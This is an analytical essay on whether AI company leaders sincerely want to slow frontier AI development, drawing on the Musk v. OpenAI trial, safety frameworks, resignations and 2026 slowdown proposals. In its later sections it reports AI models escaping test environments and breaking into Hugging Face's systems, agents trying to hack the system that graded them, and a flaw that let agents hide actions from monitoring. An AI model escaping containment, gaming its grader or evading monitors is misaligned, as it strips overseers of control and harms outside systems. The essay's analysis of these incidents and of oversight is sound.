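Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing the company, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The lawsuit exposed emails and journal entries the founders had written years earlier.

After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, a jury rejected Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI on 18 May 2026. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jurors took only two hours and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. They found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline to sue because he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (Ars Technica, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge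 agreed with it and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk promised to appeal.

Many of the emails appear in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection on the forum LessWrong. In the earliest, from 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He concluded that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first, and asked whether Musk liked the idea of a "Manhattan Project for AI". Altman was looking for a backer, so he had a reason to stress a danger that Musk already feared.

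Musk's fear of Google seems to have been real. He later told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, had not taken AI safety seriously enough. According to The New York Times, Page called Musk a "specieist" for favouring people over digital forms of life. Accounts of this quarrel are hearsay, and they disagree about when it happened. But in a private email in February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

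The emails from 2015 to 2017 contain much more about who would control AGI than about slowing it down. Musk wanted OpenAI to have "a high sense of urgency" and to achieve something significant within six to nine months. He thought it better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. In July 2017 he forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He warned that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and said this was perhaps "another reason to change course".

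That summer, OpenAI co-founder and research chief Ilya Sutskever wrote that the company would need large amounts of capital to build safe AGI. He estimated that one of Google's research groups had about 100,000 AI training chips. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that Musk also insisted OpenAI would need billions of dollars to matter beside Google. The founders discussed a for-profit company, but Musk wanted to control it at the start.

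Brockman and Sutskever objected in September 2017, reminding Musk that OpenAI was meant to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which all of them feared Hassabis might create. They said it would be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. In the same email, they admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their own decisions. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

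Brockman's journal is the most private of these records. In November 2017 he wrote that if he and Sutskever committed themselves to the non-profit and created a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk's lawyers treated these entries as confessions. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints longer passages and argues that Brockman was explaining why he should not agree to Musk's terms, which he never accepted. The judge thought the journal could support more than one interpretation, including Musk's, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026).

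The record is clearer on money. *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that Brockman acknowledged under questioning that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation and that "it definitely mattered" to him. The evidence about Sutskever is more mixed. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports his testimony that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, and that his stake was now worth about $7 billion. He could not have counted on that much money when he joined a non-profit in 2015.

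Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, testified about the 2018 meeting where Musk told staff he was leaving the board. He said Musk was unhappy with OpenAI's progress against DeepMind and wanted to move faster on his own. When Achiam called a race for AGI unsafe, Musk called him a "jackass". Colleagues later gave Achiam a small trophy with a golden donkey, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Achiam owns more than $10 million of OpenAI shares, so he had an interest in making Musk look reckless. But OpenAI says Musk wrote in January 2018 that it was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google", which fits Achiam's account.

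### Sharing control, or helping people work

In their early emails, OpenAI's founders were sympathetic to sharing AI widely. Altman wrote in June 2015 that OpenAI should use the first general AI for "individual empowerment", because a distributed future seemed safest. Brockman later suggested that many AI agents of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check. In April 2016, Musk wrote that no single company or person should control the power of AI, adding, "that is why we created OpenAI".

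Their plans for governing OpenAI were much less democratic. Altman first proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people decide how to use it for the good of the world whenever that was unclear. He suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. By November, he planned to require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails published by OpenAI. Musk agreed when Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, since "open" meant sharing the benefits, not the science, with everyone.

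According to Axios, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued in the summer of 2026 that concentrating AI in a few companies would weaken America and empower a small group of gatekeepers. Their argument is reasonable, and it also suits their businesses. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies build AI, and Meta would gain if the leading companies had less power.

There is little evidence that leaders would prefer AI that helps people do their own work better. After winning a Nobel Prize in 2024, Hassabis said that the best scientists would do incredible things when paired with AI tools, according to Nobel Prize's *Demis Hassabis* (2024). He has also said that the industry puts too little effort into projects like AlphaFold. But he was talking about which problems AI should solve first, and Google DeepMind still aims to build AGI. In these records, no leader offers to give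 up a more autonomous system so that people can keep more of their work.

### Someone less careful will do it

People who build a technology they fear usually argue that someone less careful will build it otherwise. OpenAI's founders made this argument about Google. Musk recalled in court that Google "had all the money, all the computers and all the talent" and that there was "no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to The Spectator's *The race to superintelligence*, Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI because they feared that Altman was moving too quickly and carelessly. In April 2023, Musk said he would create a third option beside Google and OpenAI, and he launched xAI that July.

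The argument holds only if AI is coming anyway, the newcomer is more careful than the company it might beat, and the newcomer's arrival does not make everyone hurry so much that the extra care is wasted.

Suppose one company is certain to build AGI first if it has no competitor, with a 20% chance of disaster. A newcomer would have an even chance of winning and, if it won, a 10% chance of disaster. If only the winner's system is dangerous and neither company changes its behaviour, the newcomer's entry lowers the overall risk to 15%. But if competition makes both companies cut corners and raises each one's risk by half, the overall risk becomes 22.5%, which is higher than it was without the newcomer. In this example, entry reduces the overall risk only if cutting corners raises each company's risk by less than a third.

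The case for entering is weaker if either company's system could cause a disaster. If the older company's risk is 20% and the newcomer's is an independent 10%, the newcomer's entry raises the chance of at least one disaster from 20% to 28%. The newcomer then makes the world safer only if it also gets the older company to reduce its own risk to below about 11%.

Founders are also poor judges of whether they are more careful than others. Musk distrusted Page and Hassabis, Brockman and Sutskever distrusted Musk, and Amodei left Altman's company to start his own. They can't all have been the safest choice. One commenter on the email collection noted that people like Musk and Altman tend to believe they can do the most important thing better than anyone else, so they would rarely think seriously about joining someone else's project to improve it.

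### What each new company added

OpenAI was already speeding up the competition for researchers before its public launch. On launch day, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was preparing "massive counteroffers" for OpenAI's whole team. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. OpenAI's largest known effect on the pace of AI competition came seven years later, with ChatGPT.

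OpenAI also contributed to safety. In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, Leike and Legg, showed how to train an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers have since used this method to make models more helpful and less harmful. It also helped turn a program that continued text into a chatbot that millions of people wanted to use, so it made AI safer and more profitable. The paper also shows that researchers at the two companies could work together on safety without starting a new race.

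Anthropic's record is similarly mixed. Before starting the company, its founders helped speed up the field at OpenAI, where Amodei led much of the work on making language models larger. Anthropic then held back the first Claude, published an early safety framework and let METR examine its unreleased models. But it also pushed OpenAI towards coding, the skill most useful for automating AI research.

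| Company | Whom its founders feared | Main effect on speed | Main effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015 | Google and DeepMind | ChatGPT, which led Google to release its own chatbot | Training on human judgements |
| Anthropic, 2021 | OpenAI | Pressure on OpenAI to focus on coding | An early safety framework and unusual outside access |
| xAI, 2023 | Google and OpenAI | More demand for chips and researchers | Little so far beyond Musk's proposal for mutual review |

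xAI is the weakest case for the argument, since none of its safety practices has clearly spread to the leading companies. It has probably added less speed than the other two as well, because it has seldom led the field.

Nobody knows how quickly AI would have advanced without these companies. Google had the researchers and the chips, and someone else might have released a popular chatbot in 2023. But the evidence that these companies sped up AI is more direct than the evidence that they made it safer. Google changed its plans within weeks of ChatGPT's release, while there is no known disaster that Anthropic prevented. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because a disaster prevented by safety work would leave no record.

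### The race to the top

Anthropic's answer to this problem is that a careful company can make its rivals more careful, which Amodei calls the race to the top. In November 2026, he said the phrase means showing that a responsible practice is possible and then using the market to spread it, not building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

The process mainly works through recruits. When someone accepts a job because of a particular practice at Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. This is plausible because the industry competes so hard for staff, though it rests on Amodei's own account.

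The mechanism should work best for cheap practices. A company might well publish a risk report to attract a researcher it would pay $60 million a year, but it would not delay a model by six months to attract the same person, because the delay could cost it tens of billions of dollars. Recruits might therefore spread reports, tests and research methods through the industry without slowing it much.

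Amodei admits "a real tension". The race to the top works better for the leading company, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". A company following this strategy has to go fast to gain influence over the others, and it cannot know in advance whether the influence will justify the speed.

Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind followed the next May. Dubach (2026) points out in *Two Anthropics* that the companies may have developed similar policies because they faced similar pressure from regulators, even though the sequence looks like rivals copying a leader.

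The dates give his suggestion some support. The British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul meeting, and Meta and xAI published theirs in February 2025, as the deadline arrived. Recruits could have praised Anthropic's policy for well over a year before then, so the deadline explains Meta's and xAI's timing better than recruits' praise does.

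Anthropic may still have influenced what governments asked for, since its policy gave them a working example. If so, a company can lead others to a safer practice, but it may need a government to get reluctant companies to adopt it.

Weaker practices can spread in the same way. In October 2024, Anthropic added an exception to its commitments in case rivals were careless. Within six months, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had also made some of their commitments conditional on what other developers do. They may have reached this idea independently, but if Anthropic takes credit for its rivals adopting safety frameworks, it has to consider that it may also have helped spread the exceptions.

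Dubach suggests comparing how fast safety practices and capabilities spread. He judges that the evidence up to May 2026 suggested capabilities spread faster. Rivals often match a new model within weeks, while the safety frameworks took between 3 and 17 months to spread.

### People who left

Employees who resign over safety give up pay, influence and often shares, so their departures are stronger evidence than an executive's interview. When Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that products had come before safety and that his team had been struggling to get compute. He joined Anthropic within weeks, so he was objecting to OpenAI rather than to building frontier AI.

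Two resignations in 2026 were harder for Anthropic to explain. Jon Benton left around the end of August and warned that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". In September, the scientist Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that Anthropic and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". Apparently, neither had seen Anthropic's example raise standards across the industry enough to persuade them to stay.

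"OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns" (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) reports that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. The person who led the writing of a company's safety reports is unusually well placed to compare what it publishes with what it does. Still, a few people can't represent thousands of employees, and satisfied employees rarely announce it.

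Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged staff who put safety first to quit in "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies" (October 2026). Staff who stay can answer with the argument their employers use, that if careful people leave, less careful ones will do the work. This argument has the same weakness for an employee as for a company, because a talented safety researcher also helps the employer release models and recruit others. It is somewhat stronger for people who can stop a release or report a danger. For example, Anthropic's safety staff persuaded Amodei to delay Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

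### Whether the words cost anything

Sceptics think leaders say these things because doing so doesn't commit them to anything. Robert Wright, in a newsletter excerpted by New Savanna, called Hassabis's support for a universal pause "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expects all the other companies to agree soon. Warnings about AI's power can also help a company raise money.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a similar charge about regulation. He believes Amodei is sincerely worried, but thinks the worry "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". In his view, Amodei has consistently supported only regulation that would give Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring everyone to adopt tests Anthropic already runs.

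One court exhibit shows why such suspicion is reasonable. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, reproduced by Willison (2026), Altman said he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does", referring to the start-up Stability AI. The release would have looked generous to the public, but Altman explained that such releases discourage others from publishing similar models and make it harder for new efforts "to get funded". OpenAI did not release an open-weight language model of that kind until 2025, so the email is evidence of Altman's reasoning rather than of a plan he carried out.

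Altman's colleagues have also questioned his word. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy. When colleagues disagree so sharply about a leader's honesty, decisions such as the Astra delay deserve more weight than his statements.

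The sceptical reading has limits. Musk and Altman worried about Google's power in private emails, before they had a company to promote. A self-interested proposal can also be a good one, and a company that already tests its models carefully can easily support a law that requires testing. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead "at many points". Some of those sacrifices, such as holding back the first Claude and refusing the Pentagon, are well documented, though none of them required Anthropic to stop training its next model.

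A leader who wants to slow down together with others could make a stronger commitment by publishing the terms in advance, including which companies must join, how long the slowdown would last and how to check compliance. The promise would take effect only if the others signed, so the leader would give up little if they refused, but their refusal would be public. By July 2026, Hassabis had gone part of the way toward such a proposal. According to Business Standard, he described a standards body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe.

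## The call to slow down in September 2026, and what followed

In July 2026, the month Hassabis published his proposal, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. By September, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed tests in which models got out of their test environments.

On 28 July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Within days it had over 1,250 signatures, according to Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research, in case that research began to outrun human control, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter,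 according to Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. Altman did not sign, but he said in an interview published the same day that developers might have to pace themselves.

Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added a comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later started Thinking Machines, was more hopeful. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that he wanted companies to design ways to coordinate before the government got involved. He also said the letter helped to establish "common knowledge", meaning that each company knows its rivals are worried and knows that they know it too. The lack of this knowledge is the main obstacle to cooperation in a stag hunt.

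### Nine hours on a Saturday

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September prompted calls in Congress for quick action on AI. With midterm elections less than two months away, members urged the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with the issue. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and ban the most advanced systems.

At 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". An hour later Musk, who had stayed out of that summer's calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz (2026) reports this sequence in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

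That day Fortune also published an interview in which Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He called it "an ill-advised moment" given "everything happening with safety", and said the company felt no pressure to list. The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was already leaning towards listing in 2027 (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). SpaceX's shares had jumped and then tumbled after its listing, and markets were still unsettled in September. OpenAI had also raised $122 billion that spring. The postponement is therefore poor evidence of how much money OpenAI would give up for safety, though staying private makes it easier to pause a training run without alarming shareholders.

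In the same interview, Altman said he would have no problem standing up to investors if he needed to pause or stop development, and he alluded to a pact with other companies to slow down (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*).

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei said he wrote when he did partly because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He argued that extra time would be useful now because today's models are capable enough for researchers to study how such behaviour arises.

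His plan has three steps. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who would check whether it kept its safety promises, examine how it trains its models and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. Third, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. The easiest of these would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing before release would be harder, a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still, and a full slowdown hardest of all.

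Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which meant letting outsiders see how fast it was going. It made any limits on speed depend on other companies and governments.

Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He seems to have meant something milder by pacing than Amodei, who wanted explicit limits on the rate of progress. Altman wrote that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) take significant resources. Under Altman's version, a company that found a way to monitor its models with fewer resources could speed up again.

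### The antitrust obstacle

Four rivals can't simply sign a contract to slow down, because American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Such agreements make customers pay more for less. A promise to train smaller models or release them later would look a lot like one. Even if a friendly administration declined to prosecute, customers could still sue for three times their losses. Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

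A court that saw only later releases and healthy profits could struggle to tell whether firms had slowed down together for safety or were acting as a cartel. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can both be worth more if they slow down together, because they avoid a disaster. Members of a cartel also do better by holding back together, but they gain at their customers' expense.

The law still allows each company to slow down on its own, announce it and hope that others respond, provided that they have not agreed to do so. According to the Los Angeles Times, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* reports that he had warned in July that a slowdown must not "feel like collusion among the frontier labs". These views are consistent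 if he thinks a company's own safety work needs no exemption but a shared speed limit might.

Firms can achieve quite a lot by deciding separately. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pace themselves without a contract as long as each can see the other's progress, so Amodei's first step could help with the second even without a change in the law.

### Two refusals and an accord

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic that Saturday night to slow down without waiting for the government. "If you don't," he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an industry's attempt to bend the rules in its favour.

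The later steps of Amodei's plan needed help from the US and Chinese governments, but Trump rejected a slowdown and Chinese state media dismissed the plan as an attempt to contain China. The two governments did set up their hotline for AI incidents that month.

On 29 September, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. A committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes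 any problems reported.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Hindustan Times reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign. It also reports that Trump was considering a ten-member committee on AI safety, but does not say how the committee would work.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may train. The accord does extend a weaker form of Amodei's first step to companies that had not promised it, since it asks for an outside evaluator but not one with an employee's access. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The president's approval probably makes those meetings less risky for them, though it would not protect an agreement on pace from a lawsuit.

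### Eleven days at OpenAI

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped using its most capable models internally and stopped training them with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Including the two-week pause it disclosed in August, OpenAI had interrupted work on its strongest models for about 25 days.

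During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that popular web software relies on. Separately, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system, in which they had found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

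OpenAI says that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it gives no figure, and its place in the November rankings showed no obvious damage. The pause was closer to an emergency stop, which a company would have reason to make whatever its rivals were doing, than to a decision to develop AI more slowly. Even so, OpenAI stopped for a couple of weeks while its rivals carried on, so Gao was wrong that nobody would stop alone, at least for a pause that short.

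### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic installed its first embedded evaluators within five weeks of the essay, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

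Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly challenge the redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Anthropic later made heavy use of its right to redact on METR's November report.

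Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own reviewers.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf objects that those supervisors have power because the government requires them to be there. He expects evaluators who earn a fraction of what the company's employees earn to end up applying for jobs there. The arrangement reminds him of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. METR takes no payment for its work, which removes one of Andersen's conflicts of interest but not the attraction of a much larger salary at the company. Karpf also quotes a critic, SE Gyges, who points out that Anthropic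 can revoke METR's authority at any time. A law could remove that power more easily than it could close the pay gap.

### Five principles and a later start

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay that asked for such a law. He proposed five principles for companies at or near the frontier, and described steps that Anthropic was already taking. The table compares the principles with Anthropic's steps, based on accounts in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

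| Principle | What the law would do | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Require assessments when training or internal use begins, as well as at release, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Let a public body, or outsiders it licenses, test models, with power to block their release, training or internal use | Admits outside reviewers, who have no power to block anything |
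| Embedded evaluators | Require near-employee access | Hosts METR's team |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Impose a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve its successor | Is trying out a 14-day wait |
| Pacing the frontier | Let the authorities block models that reach a level of capability without matching safeguards | Has put off training its next model by at least six weeks |

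Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules.

The 14-day wait will slow Anthropic by less than 14 days, because its researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If a new model makes research 25% faster, two weeks of work with the old model would take 11.2 days with the new one, so the wait delays research by just under three days. A 90-day wait would delay it by 18 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the delays would be seven days and 45 days. Such a rule therefore slows research most when a model is a large improvement on the last, which is when people most need time to study it.

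Postponing training is a larger concession. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no security incident had caused the delay. Small-scale research continues. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that make its models more capable, and is moving more than 100 others.

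This sacrifice, unlike Anthropic's earlier ones, delayed the training of its next model. The company had told investors in October that Amodei's call to slow down did not describe its own timelines. Either its plans changed within weeks, or that statement was mainly legal caution.

The cost is hard to judge from outside. Anthropic can use the spare chips to serve customers, and a better-prepared training run may recover some of the lost time. Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day of the announcement, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. But investors may have been reacting to something else Amodei wrote, that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own and that Claude had sped this up. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day.

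### OpenAI's version

Hours later, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and loosening those limits as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control.

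Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) points out that the post leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on how well models predict text. But outsiders can't verify its published figures because they come from its private code, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

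Diario TI also notes that the main difference between the two plans is that OpenAI's relies on an agreement between companies and Anthropic's on law. OpenAI's plan looks quicker but raises the antitrust problem, since rivals would be agreeing on how good their products may become. Anthropic's plan avoids that problem but requires action by Congress, which Democrats will control from January.

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained in its post about making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. The post came eleven weeks after four leaders publicly agreed on the need for a slower pace, and two months after the accord. The pact that Altman had hinted at, whatever became of it, had not given OpenAI that knowledge.

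### Whether anyone slowed down

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google kept releasing Gemini models in quick succession. Anthropic and OpenAI said they meant to moderate their pace, not to stop. Neither Google nor xAI is known to have delayed a model because of the September appeal, although Hassabis and Musk had both endorsed it.

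Releases are an imperfect guide to whether companies slowed down, because a model released in November could have been trained before September. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic is more informative, because it covers the period up to 29 October, almost seven weeks after the essay. Anthropic's clearest slowdown, the postponed training, began only after that date.

Even a complete six-week stop would leave most of the recent acceleration in place. A company working at twice its old speed for the other 46 weeks of the year would make as much progress as it used to make in 92 weeks, or 77% more than it used to make in a year. Progress still seems fast, as Amodei said in September that it would.

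How much Anthropic spends is less certain evidence of whether it is slowing down. Its huge spending commitments and record share sale don't look like preparations for a slowdown, but the same chips can train a new model or serve customers with an old one. If the company is slowing its research, the share of its compute spending that goes to serving customers should rise in its next accounts.

### Trapped, calculating or too timid

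The leaders behaved roughly as people would if they sincerely wanted to slow down but could not do it alone. They made small sacrifices, asked for rules to cover the rest and complained that they couldn't see what their rivals were doing. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's later start fit this account. But neither company suffered obvious harm from these steps, so competition seems to leave them more room to slow down alone than their leaders suggest.

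After that Saturday in September, each leader knew that the others claimed to want a slower pace. In a stag hunt, that knowledge should have made a joint slowdown much more likely, if they believed one another. Eleven weeks later they still had no shared limit. They may have been in a prisoner's dilemma instead, antitrust law may have stopped them, or they may have wanted a slowdown less than they said. Outsiders can't tell which without the leaders' own estimates of the danger and of the profit they would give up, and the leaders have published neither.

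Karpf notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic was preparing its share sale when Amodei wrote his first essay, which presented the company as the responsible one. The order of events partly supports the view that the motive was commercial, because Anthropic made its cheaper promise before the listing and announced the more expensive delay 11 days after it. But the second essay can't have been meant to sell those shares, because investors had already bought them.

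Politics explains the timing better. A company that expects to be regulated anyway has good reason to propose the rules first. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. The first essay appeared during the panic in Congress, and the second as Anthropic prepared for control of Congress to change.

Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the Canadian AI company Cohere, fears that established companies would protect themselves, and he objects to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". His concern has some basis, since Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would give companies more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows equally, the leader will probably stay ahead. But some of Amodei's proposals would be awkward for Anthropic.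 A wait of 60 to 90 days would most disadvantage the company with the most capable new model, and his proposals would leave AI companies exposed to state laws and lawsuits.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with Amodei on state laws and liability but calls what Anthropic counts as the top in its race to the top "still woefully inadequate". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, suggests sarcastically that Altman could do something about it himself. The companies' conduct up to December supports this criticism best. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two for safety work, but by early December the known delays were 11 days at OpenAI after the essay and at least six weeks at Anthropic.

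The criticism also fits every explanation of motive, because a trapped, calculating or protective leader might do about this much. Anthropic has said it will postpone its training run again if its security and alignment work is not good enough by January. A second postponement will be harder than the first if OpenAI or Google has just released something better.
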